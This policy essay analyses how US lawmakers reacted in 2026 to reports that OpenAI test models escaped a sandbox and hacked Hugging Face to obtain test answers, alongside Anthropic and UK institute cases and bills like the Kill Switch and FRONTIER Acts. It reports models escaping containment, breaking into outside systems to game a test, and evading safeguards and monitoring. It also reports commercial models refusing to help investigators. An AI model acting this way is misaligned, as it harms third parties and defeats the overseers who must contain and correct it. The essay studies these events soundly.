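On July 16, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems over a weekend. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent accessed some internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know which model the agent had used.

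On July 21 OpenAI said the models were its own. It had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and had reduced their usual refusals to find out what they could do. The models left their sandbox, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers, and broke in to get them. OpenAI (2026) described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company had never meant to release.

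Anthropic then searched its records of 141,006 evaluation runs for similar cases, and reported on July 30 that Claude models had got into the systems of three outside organisations. The models had reached the internet because an outside testing company's test environment was misconfigured. According to CFO Dive, Anthropic thought that clearer instructions to the model would probably have prevented this. On August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute reported a further case, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. The model was deliberately given internet access for that test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

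Unlike with the blackmail test, the public first learned of the break-in from its victim, Hugging Face, which could not say whose models were responsible until OpenAI came forward. The news came out in instalments, which makes the breach less like a plane crash, which is over in minutes, but gave lawmakers a new reason to return to the subject every week or two.

### A kill switch bill that may not cover the breach

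Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would direct the Department of Homeland Security to make large AI companies keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users or shut it down. Companies would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. If the department found that such an incident had occurred, it could order the company to act, including by shutting the model down. Ignoring an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

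The bill text that Lieu posted is time-stamped July 13, three days before Hugging Face's announcement and eight days before OpenAI's. Office of Congressman Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), published on July 23, nevertheless presents the bill as a response. It says that OpenAI's model "went rogue" and claims that the bill addresses the problems caused by this incident and by two Anthropic models that the Commerce Department had restricted in June. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* notes the order of events, but its headline overstates it, since the sponsors had drafted the bill by then but not introduced it.

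Some endorsements in the announcement read as if no incident had happened yet. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for acting "before a crisis forces the question". Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, another advocacy group, cited controlled tests in which models had tried to disable their own oversight. So controlled tests were already part of the case for the bill, and the breach gave its sponsors a better example.

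The bill's main weakness as a response to the breach is that a covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were in the middle of a structured test. The definition of a "loss-of-control scenario", the category that best fits the breach, has the same exclusion. On the most natural reading, OpenAI would have had nothing to report, and the government could not have ordered it to do anything. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI site, also notes that the bill limits reporting to events outside testing.

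One can reasonably argue, however, that the exemption for red-teaming doesn't cover the breach. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and nobody controlled the environment once the models had left their sandbox. Hugging Face had also never agreed to take part in a test. Exempting tests makes sense when the misbehaviour harms nobody, as with the blackmail of a fictional engineer, but that reason doesn't apply when models break into another company.

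This argument is stronger as policy than as a reading of the text, because the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing that meets several conditions, including a controlled environment, so "other" structured testing presumably means tests that don't meet all of them. OpenAI could argue that its test was still running when the models entered Hugging Face, since they were looking for the answers. It could also argue that a hacking exam was never red-teaming, because its purpose was to score the models rather than to find their flaws. An agency or court might still side with the victim, but the sponsors could avoid the dispute by exempting only tests whose effects stay inside a controlled environment.

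If the testing exclusion did not apply, the breach would probably qualify as a loss-of-control scenario, though not on the scale of the harm, which would require at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. In a loss-of-control scenario, a model pursues a goal its developer did not intend. OpenAI might reply that its models were pursuing exactly the goal it had set, a good result on the test, by means it had not intended. But the bill's examples include altering safety restrictions without permission and subverting a monitoring mechanism. In a letter published in September, Senator Richard Blumenthal accused OpenAI's agents of a sprawling campaign to evade both safeguards and monitoring (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026).

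The main model was an internal prototype, but that probably wouldn't exempt it from the bill. The bill applies to companies that offer a powerful AI system to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. OpenAI sells access to its other models, so it would almost certainly qualify. A "covered technology" is any AI system developed with computing power worth more than $100 million, whether or not outsiders can use it. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the company is covered only for the particular systems it sells. But that reading would exempt every new model until it had earned $500 million in a previous calendar year, which the sponsors are very unlikely to have wanted.

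Even with a broader definition, the bill would not have fit the breach well. OpenAI could switch off its models, and it deactivated the prototype after the incident. It had failed to keep them in the sandbox, but the bill does not require companies to contain or monitor models during tests. The 15-day deadline would probably not have brought the news out sooner, since OpenAI went public five days after Hugging Face. A kill switch would have helped more if OpenAI knew that its models were loose and hesitated to stop them, as Senator Josh Hawley later alleged. But unless the government gave an order, the company would still decide when to use the switch.

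### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

The other bill introduced on July 23, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), had a longer public history. Its sponsors, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already circulated a broader draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, dated June 2. That draft covered subjects ranging from school curricula to the cooling of data centres. The *FRONTIER Act* took up the draft's central part, its rules for frontier models.

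The text of the FRONTIER Act is time-stamped 10:56 a.m. on July 22, the morning after OpenAI's disclosure, so its drafters had only a little time to react to the breach. Comparing it with the June draft shows what changed in the seven weeks between them.

| Subject | Draft of June 2 | Bill of July 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that developers must report | Unauthorised access to a model's weights; failure of its risk-mitigation measures; loss of control | Unauthorised access to a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control; deception of the developer, except in tests designed to elicit it |
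| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred |
| Who must report | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million a year | All frontier developers |
| Risks from models used inside the company | Published safety framework must cover them, including models that get around oversight | That item is gone; large developers must send the government a summary of these risks, normally every three months |
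| Information cut from published reports | Developer keeps it for five years | Developer keeps it and also sends the government an uncut copy |
| Emergency orders | None | Commerce Department can restrict or suspend a model |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None |

The FRONTIER Act would probably have required OpenAI to report the breach. Loss of control counts as an incident even if nobody is harmed, and the bill has no exemption for losing control during a test. Reports must state whether the incident involved a company's internal use of a model, so the bill clearly covers unreleased models. It would apply to the prototype only if the prototype exceeded the bill's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The bill does not define "loss of control", but OpenAI would struggle to argue that it still controlled a model that had escaped from its sandbox and was breaking into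 another company, even if it could have switched the model off.

The FRONTIER Act is stricter than California's SB 53 on loss of control, which SB 53 covers only when someone is killed or injured. Although the Act fits the breach well, the breach did not shape this provision, because the June draft already listed loss of control in the same words.

Two of the changes made the bill a slightly worse match for the Hugging Face breach. The June draft counted any failure of a model's "risk-mitigation measures" as an incident, which clearly describes a leaking sandbox. The drafters removed this, perhaps because it might also have covered every time a user tricked a chatbot into breaking its rules. They also removed the requirement for developers to explain how they deal with models that circumvent oversight during internal use. Drafters responding to the breach would have had good reason to keep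 both provisions.

### Does the breach explain the 72-hour deadline?

Of the changes, the shorter deadline looks most like a reaction to the breach. The clock also starts earlier, when a developer has grounds to believe that an incident has occurred, so developers must report sooner than the shorter deadline alone would require. Changing a deadline takes a drafter a few minutes, so Obernolte and Trahan's staff could have done it on the day of OpenAI's announcement.

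They also had an obvious reason to shorten the deadline even without the breach. New York's RAISE Act already set a 72-hour deadline, as had California's vetoed SB 1047. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own incident-reporting rules on AI developers, so the deadline proposed in June would have given companies five times as long to report as New York's rule does. The new deception clause also follows California's SB 53 almost word for word. The changes look like an effort to make the federal bill match the state laws it would displace.

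The drafters also added cyber weapons to the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that a model might help someone build. The breach could have prompted this, but AI hacking had been a prominent worry since Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April. And the addition concerns people who use a model to help them build weapons, while the June draft already covered attacks by a model acting on its own.

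The largest addition gives the Secretary of Commerce power to suspend or restrict a frontier model, including one used only inside the company. An initial order lasts up to 45 days, and a final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed. The Secretary would have to find an imminent risk that a single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. No one has reported that the breach caused harm on that scale, but because the test is risk rather than harm already done, the Secretary might have been able to justify an order before the models were contained.

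This part of the bill probably didn't begin with OpenAI's disclosure. Its roughly seventeen pages set out hearings, deadlines and appeals in detail, which is a lot to write overnight. It also makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, which suggests that the June export controls are the more likely inspiration.

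After an incident, the government could order an independent assessment of one of the largest developers, and the assessors would have a right to see unredacted records. Whatever prompted this provision, it would have been useful after the breach. OpenAI did let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate what its models had done, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described their investigation as incomplete and limited in scope. The loss of whistleblower protection would make such scrutiny harder. The FRONTIER Act lets members of the public report incidents confidentially, but it does not protect an employee whose company finds out about the report.

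### Subramanyam's containment proposal

Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, cited the breach as his reason for wanting to add specific containment guidelines to the bill. In Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, he explains that the bill assumes companies will contain their models and encourages outside experts to check. He hoped a committee would take up the bill in September. The shorter deadline, by contrast, has no documented link to the breach.

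He had found a gap in the July text. It requires large developers to publish how they protect a model's weights from theft or tampering, but its list of required topics doesn't specifically cover protecting outsiders from a model during a test.

A rule that simply required isolation might not fill the gap. OpenAI described its test environment as "highly isolated", so it might have believed that it was complying. A requirement to monitor tests as they run, and to stop them when a model reaches the internet, might have limited the damage more reliably. A containment rule would suit Anthropic's three cases better, because a routine inspection might have found the misconfigured environment. Such a rule would not have prevented the UK institute's incident, because the testers had deliberately connected the model to the internet.

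After the Colgan Air crash, it was easier for Congress to require 1,500 flight hours than to describe good stall training. Containment poses a similar problem. Lawmakers can easily write a rule that bans internet access during dangerous tests, but some tests need that access. Subramanyam seemed aware of this and was asking for advice on how to write the rules.

Hugging Face supported a different reform. Ian Reynolds, who works on public policy for the company, called for standard rules on disclosing such incidents. Unlike a staged test, the breach had a victim with its own views on what Congress should do.

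### Letters, a subpoena and Hawley's inquiry

Anthropic made its disclosure shortly before Congress's summer break. Trahan wrote the same day that "we can't run AI safety on the honor system" and that Congress must hold hearings and advance the FRONTIER Act when it returned.

In the meantime, members of Congress wrote to OpenAI. On July 31, Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, asked for a briefing. They wanted to know how the models had got around their safeguards and why nobody had noticed sooner (House Committee on Homeland Security Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). On August 10, Representative Greg Casar asked for the incident logs and called for oversight hearings. OpenAI answered on August 31 without releasing the logs, and Casar's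 office published a follow-up letter calling the response "insufficient".

State officials moved just as quickly, had more power to compel answers, and didn't need new AI laws to start asking questions. Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced a letter from 15 states on August 3. Alabama, one of the 15, went further three weeks later. Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports that Steve Marshall had issued a subpoena, which, unlike a letter, OpenAI cannot ignore.

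The most serious step in Congress was an inquiry opened on September 9 by Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee that oversees disaster management. He gave OpenAI until October 1 to answer 16 questions and hand over documents. He called the company "reckless" for not acting more drastically once its researchers knew the agents had gone rogue. He also complained that OpenAI had redacted important details from its account of the breach.

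Axios reports that Hawley's letter cited both the breach and three Anthropic researchers who had said that week that AI had a greater than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* quotes him attributing the inquiry to "new, disturbing evidence". That evidence came from OpenAI's own investigation, which the company had published in late August. Hawley might have acted later or not at all if OpenAI had said nothing after July, or if the Anthropic researchers had kept quiet.

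Hawley and Blumenthal, who both wrote to OpenAI on September 9, already had a 2025 bill that covered the problem. Its broad definition of a loss-of-control scenario fits the breach better than the definition in the Kill Switch Act.

Other lawmakers used the breach to argue against sudden government restrictions on American AI models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, the commercial models it first turned to refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. In a Senate letter published in August by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), the lawmakers cited this episode and warned that companies and governments might switch to Chinese models if American ones became unreliable. Hugging Face had said, however, that its experience was not an argument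 against safety measures.

Like mass shootings in debates over state gun laws, the breach prompted discussion without settling what the response should be. In a single letter, Ogles and Ramirez asked how the test had gone wrong and noted that safeguards against misuse can also keep defenders from using AI models.

### What the breach changed in its first two months

The breach strongly affected lawmakers' attention. A year earlier, the blackmail test had prompted questions from one congressman at a hearing about China. The breach led to a Senate inquiry, a bipartisan request from the leaders of a House subcommittee, and an investigation in Alabama, all directed at OpenAI. Warnings from Anthropic's researchers explain some of the attention in September, but the July and August letters came before them.

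The breach had at most a small effect on the introduction of bills. The Kill Switch Act was nearly final before anyone announced the breach, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors had published most of its main ideas in June. Both bills' sponsors may have introduced them sooner to take advantage of the news, but the approaching summer break would also explain why they chose the same week in late July.

Neither bill's text as introduced shows convincing signs of the breach's influence. The Kill Switch Act's posted text is too early to reflect the breach. The FRONTIER Act's text could reflect it, but the changes have better explanations, and some of them made the bill fit the breach less well. Subramanyam's containment language would have been clear evidence of influence, since he said the breach had prompted it, but in the summer it was still a proposal without agreed wording.

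There is no sign that either bill had reached a vote by mid-September, when Subramanyam had hoped a committee would be amending the FRONTIER Act. The lack of a vote is only weak evidence that the breach failed as a focusing event. Congress already had an oil-spill bill pending when the Exxon Valdez ran aground, and the Senate still took more than four months to pass its own version.

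## Did the incidents cause the change, or did something else?

Washington's attitude to frontier AI began to change in April 2026, three months before OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face. By December, members of Congress were proposing to license frontier models and to put government evaluators inside the companies that build them. Many sponsors cited the breach, but several had written their bills before it became public. The sponsors had other reasons to act, including a model that was unusually good at hacking, warnings from AI companies' staff, and an election.

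### Mythos and the export controls

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the shift in Washington to Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. Until then, the Trump administration had mostly dismissed national security worries about AI and concentrated on stopping states from regulating it. Afterwards, senior officials talked about requiring approval before release, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medicines. On June 1, the White House issued an order setting up voluntary government reviews of new models' hacking abilities.

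Lori Trahan's account is the strongest evidence that Mythos was a cause. Jay Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill that overrode state AI laws, and Trahan wrote that the model's hacking ability had motivated her to do so. They released their draft, dated June 2, about eight weeks after Mythos was announced, and its rules for frontier models became the FRONTIER Act. But Bullock says the two negotiated for months, so Mythos may have led them to complete a deal they were already discussing.

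Mythos Preview had also escaped from a sandbox and e-mailed a researcher, but Trahan cited the model's capabilities rather than its misbehavior. A model that can break into a bank for its user is alarming even if it follows every instruction. The announcement is therefore a competing explanation for the change, separate from test incidents, even though Anthropic learned about the hacking ability through testing.

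On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models. It barred foreign nationals from using one of them, Claude Fable 5, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from the public. Bullock thought this showed the urgent need for a federal law, because officials had improvised with powers that Congress never designed for AI and had given the company no due process. That argument could appeal to people who normally oppose regulation, since a statute would also limit what the government could do. Six weeks later the FRONTIER Act proposed such limits, and the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cited the two restricted models alongside the breach.

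### Children, jobs and electricity bills

More bills have advanced because of chatbots' harm to children than because of anything a model has done in a test. In December 2025, a House subcommittee advanced over a dozen bills on online harms to children, some of them about chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The GUARD Act cleared a Senate committee unanimously the following April, with bereaved parents attending. In June, Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis introduced a bill requiring parental settings and safer design. *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children* (2026), from Schiff's office, presents the bill as a response to children's growing reliance on chatbots for emotional support.

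On July 20, the day before OpenAI's disclosure, President Trump met Senate Republicans who were trying to assemble a package of AI laws around the Kids Online Safety Act. Child safety helps explain why Congress was working on AI, but not the rules for frontier models, since a law on how chatbots treat teenagers would do nothing about a model that leaves its sandbox. The two subjects were also competing for time, as *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026) counted only 33 working days left that year when both chambers would be sitting.

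The public had also soured on AI before the breach. In June, Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* described voters' worries about jobs, child safety and the energy that data centres use, and quoted Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, saying that "the public has turned against AI". *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) found that 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. That single poll, taken after the breach, can't show whether the breach changed anyone's mind.

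Voters' everyday concerns also had a better chance of producing a law that autumn. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported in late September that the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a fairly weak one on consumers' electricity costs.

### Warnings from inside the companies

On July 28 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. OpenAI had disclosed the breach a week earlier, which may have encouraged some employees to sign. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the industry must slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day.

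Between the letter and Amodei's statement, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the race to build self-improving models might end in human extinction. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reports that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a Senate bill, and that people close to the talks described the resignation as its main motive. Thune, as majority leader, largely controls what reaches the Senate floor, and Cruz chairs the committee where the Hawley–Blumenthal bill had sat for a year. Their involvement gave the new bill a better chance than most AI bills.

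If the sources meant that Coxon's resignation started the talks, the dates contradict them. Whitford (2026) reported in *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor* that on July 30, about six weeks before the resignation, Klobuchar said she and Thune would advance an AI bill "immediately" after the August recess. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)* summarises a report that the three senators had come close to proposing a bill before disagreements with Anthropic held it up. The company wanted developers to be required to disclose risks publicly, and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power.

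Coxon's resignation more likely revived a stalled negotiation. The breach is a more likely cause of the July push, since Klobuchar spoke nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, at a hearing partly about AI threats to communication networks. But three senators were already close to agreement, so they had probably started before the breach, perhaps because of Mythos.

The revival was short. On September 10, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that the senators might introduce the bill the following week. They were discussing a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill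 would let Washington block unsafe models*. Within a day of the first report, the negotiators were disagreeing about how far the bill should go. By September 29 the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the election.

Insiders' warnings did help other bills. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, credits them with reviving the Kill Switch Act and other proposals. Their effect is hard to separate from that of the breach because lawmakers heard about both together. Senator Bernie Sanders planned a closed briefing for colleagues that September, with speakers including Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped investigate the breach. In the same week, Trahan, Don Beyer and eight other House members wrote to their leaders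 demanding urgent action. *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) cites both the breach and the insiders' warnings as background, but the passages it quotes from the letter mention only the incidents, which the members called "warning shots".

### What the companies asked for

AI companies were lobbying for a federal law before the breach. OpenAI published a blueprint for one on June 2, the same week Altman met congressional leaders (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). On September 9 the company e-mailed congressional offices, urging them to pass "foundational" safety legislation. Rahm Emanuel, Barack Obama's former chief of staff, told the Associated Press that he had never known an industry to ask for regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*).

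The companies had an ordinary commercial reason to want a federal law. California and New York already had laws on frontier models, and Illinois passed a bill just before the June draft came out. A single national law that displaced state rules would be simpler to follow and perhaps weaker.

Anthropic's own proposal illustrates how a company can want a law without wanting a strict one. In October Politico obtained a draft bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk that it would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Hashim (2026), in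 *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder than before to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic said it had been advocating these policies since June, so the breach did not prompt them.

Lobbying probably helped keep the subject under discussion, but it also slowed the one bill that had the majority leader's support. Lobbying seems to have mainly affected what the bills would require.

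### The election

The midterm elections first delayed legislation and then changed what Democrats would accept. Speaker Mike Johnson signalled in September that the House would not act on AI before recessing until after Election Day. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, gave a more general explanation: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." He said this two months after OpenAI's disclosure, so he evidently didn't consider the breach such a moment.

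Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, and this has already affected how bills treat state laws. In June, Trahan accepted a three-year override of state laws on AI development (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By December she had revised the FRONTIER Act so that it no longer overrode stronger state laws, and Obernolte was not formally a sponsor of the new version. Hashim, Irwin and Ford, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), call the absence of preemption from all three leading bills "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

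The election is the most likely reason for Trahan's change, since she would no longer need to offer preemption in exchange for Republican support in the next House. But it can't be the only reason preemption lost support, because Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican sponsoring one of the other bills, wants to leave her state room to set safeguards.

### An accord and two state laws

On September 14 Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". Fifteen days later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, as Arnold & Porter (November 2026) explain in *What's In A Name?*

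Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These standards could cover how a company tests a model it never intends to release, which many of the proposed laws would not. But the commitments remain voluntary. The timing suggests the September warnings and the companies' calls for regulation mattered more to the agreement than the breach did, though Trump has not publicly credited any of them.

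California went further and passed two laws, which LaCasse describes. Governor Newsom had signed both by mid-September. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations" by January 1, 2028, to assess the risks of new frontier models on the market. AB 1405 requires a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and is meant to stop unregistered firms from selling the audits it covers.

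Legislators introduced both bills in early 2025, before the breach, so neither law began as a response to it. The breach may have made them easier to sign. But SB 813 concerns models that companies release, so it would not have covered the internal prototype mainly responsible for the breach. AB 1405 regulates auditors and doesn't specify which models they must examine.

### Three federal proposals

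The revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act draft would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ most in who tests the models and when.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It relies on independent organisations to evaluate models and sets no binding federal safety standards. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who cosponsored the July version, justified it in a statement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office by pointing to a system that "broke out of its own developer's testing environment" that same week. The July bill covered loss of control during tests, as well as models that companies used only internally.

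On December 3, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he had cited both the warnings from industry and developers' loss of control over "rogue collusive AI agents". But requiring approval for releases is a poor match for the breach, because OpenAI had never planned to release its prototype and so would have had no reason to apply.

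The SAFE AI Act, from Maloy and the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, is the strictest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the regulator could limit how fast a company's models gained new abilities. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

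The sponsors of a bipartisan outline for AI safety legislation made the clearest link to test incidents. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Beyer cites recent incidents and experts' warnings. Maloy mentions neither and argues for clear rules and outside checks.

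The liability provision fits the breach better than anything in the two July bills, because Hugging Face was a third party and OpenAI had not intended its models to break in. The duty to test models before internal use fits less well, because OpenAI's models escaped during a test. A government evaluator on site might have noticed the escape sooner, but could equally have missed it, as OpenAI's staff did.

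The SAFE AI Act's limits on the growth of capabilities closely resemble what the employees had asked for in *Pacing the Frontier*, and nothing about the Hugging Face breach made them necessary. The act thus seems to respond to both test incidents and warnings from inside the companies. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately.

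| Bill | Do its supporters cite test incidents? | Would it cover an unreleased model under test? | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Yes, but only a year after introducing it | It requires testing before release, not incident reports | Not enacted; in committee since September 2025 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Yes | Probably not, because it exempts structured testing | Not enacted; introduced July 2026 |
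| FRONTIER Act (Trahan; Obernolte co-led the July version) | Yes, including a cosponsor of the July version | The July version would | Not enacted; Trahan has revised it |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Yes, in his September essay | Approval applies to releases | Introduced December 3, 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer) | Yes, two of the three sponsors | Yes, before the company uses it internally | Discussion draft |
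| Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune bill | People close to the talks cited Coxon's resignation | No published text | Talks stalled in September 2026 |

Congress has passed no law on frontier models. On August 3, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected topics, listed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. That law deals with sexual images published without consent. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared House committees by mid-September, but none had reached the floor.

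Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act a month before all unfinished bills lapse, so he can hardly have expected it to pass this year. It makes more sense as a starting point for negotiations in 2027, when his party will be in charge.

### Without the Hugging Face breach

The drafts written before the breach became public give a fairly good idea of what would have happened without it. Trahan and Obernolte's June draft already contained incident reporting and independent verification, and the posted text of the Kill Switch Act predates the disclosures. Warner unveiled his own plan, which included safety tests before release, on July 21, the day OpenAI came forward, according to The Framework (2026), so he can't have written it in response to that day's news.

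*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, already sets out the bill's new regulator and its definition of an incident, and the file name includes the date July 21. Unless the staff rewrote most of the bill within hours, those parts came from the seven weeks of discussion that followed the June draft. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing institute, gave the same explanation when endorsing the new version, crediting "substantial engagement and feedback" in a statement that Capitol Releases reproduces.

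Without the breach, both July bills would probably have appeared that summer in much the same form, and California would probably have passed its two laws. The inquiries into OpenAI would not have happened, and sponsors would have lacked their best example. Hawley and Blumenthal used the breach to demand a vote on their 2025 bill, writing that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed lingering doubts about what agents could do. The SAFE AI Act is harder to judge because its sponsors published their outline only in November. Without the breach, they might well have left out liability to third parties or found fewer supporters.

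Coxon would probably have resigned even without the breach, since the stated reason was the race to build self-improving models. But Congress might have taken less notice if it had not spent the summer hearing about escaped models. The breach may therefore account for some of the influence that people credit to the warnings.

More would have been different without Mythos. There would probably have been no June order and no export controls, and Trahan might not have joined Obernolte, leaving the FRONTIER Act without its leading Democrat. If one event in 2026 opened the policy window for frontier AI, it was more likely Mythos than the breach. The breach came when the window was already open and gave advocates a vivid reason to hurry.

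### Do repeated incidents build pressure?

Within two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute reported cases of their own, which made it harder to explain the incident as one company's mistake. By September, lawmakers were writing about "recent incidents" in the plural. Baumgartner and Jones argued that minor events can add up to have the effect of one disaster, and smaller spills after the Exxon Valdez helped keep Congress's attention on oil.

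The bills also became stricter as the year went on. In June the leading proposal was mainly about transparency and audits, and by December two bills would have made federal approval or federal standards compulsory. Growing pressure from the incidents could explain this, but so could the insiders' warnings or the Democrats' victory, which came in the same months.

Repetition can also make incidents seem normal, especially when they do little lasting harm. If a victim contains a breach and the developer investigates it, an AI company could argue that the safeguards worked, as the nuclear industry did after Three Mile Island. The argument would sound more convincing after several such cases.

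Attention had also partly moved on by December. In the first week of the month, both chambers held angry hearings on whether Nvidia's chips had reached China, while the NSA was urging immediate action on weaknesses in encryption. Downs would have predicted some loss of interest in the breach by then. Birkland allowed two years for a focusing event to show its effects, which here means until July 2028. If the new Congress holds a vote without another incident to prompt it, that would suggest the pressure had lasted. If leaders won't schedule a vote until there is a worse breach, Warner's rule will have held.

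## Who decides which AI incidents lawmakers hear about?

When an incident comes from a staged test, the developer usually decides whether lawmakers hear about it. It chooses what to test for, which results to publish and how to describe them. Journalists, advocates and bill sponsors then choose from what the developer has published. The best-known incidents therefore come from companies that look for misbehaviour and publish what they find, whether or not their models behave worse than others.

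### From a test to a hearing

The blackmail test went through every stage. Anthropic described it in a system card, headlines left out most of its conditions, and it then appeared in Amodei's essay and the staff analysis for California legislators.

News coverage condensed the findings about the Hugging Face breach in the same way. On August 26, 2026, OpenAI published a 37-page report, and researchers from METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page one, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Three days later, Axios published *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), which put first the discovery that the agents had "built an organization". A list of five discoveries can easily omit the researchers' warning that they relied on AI models to read most of the records, and that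 these models might have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were.

### Why candid companies look worse

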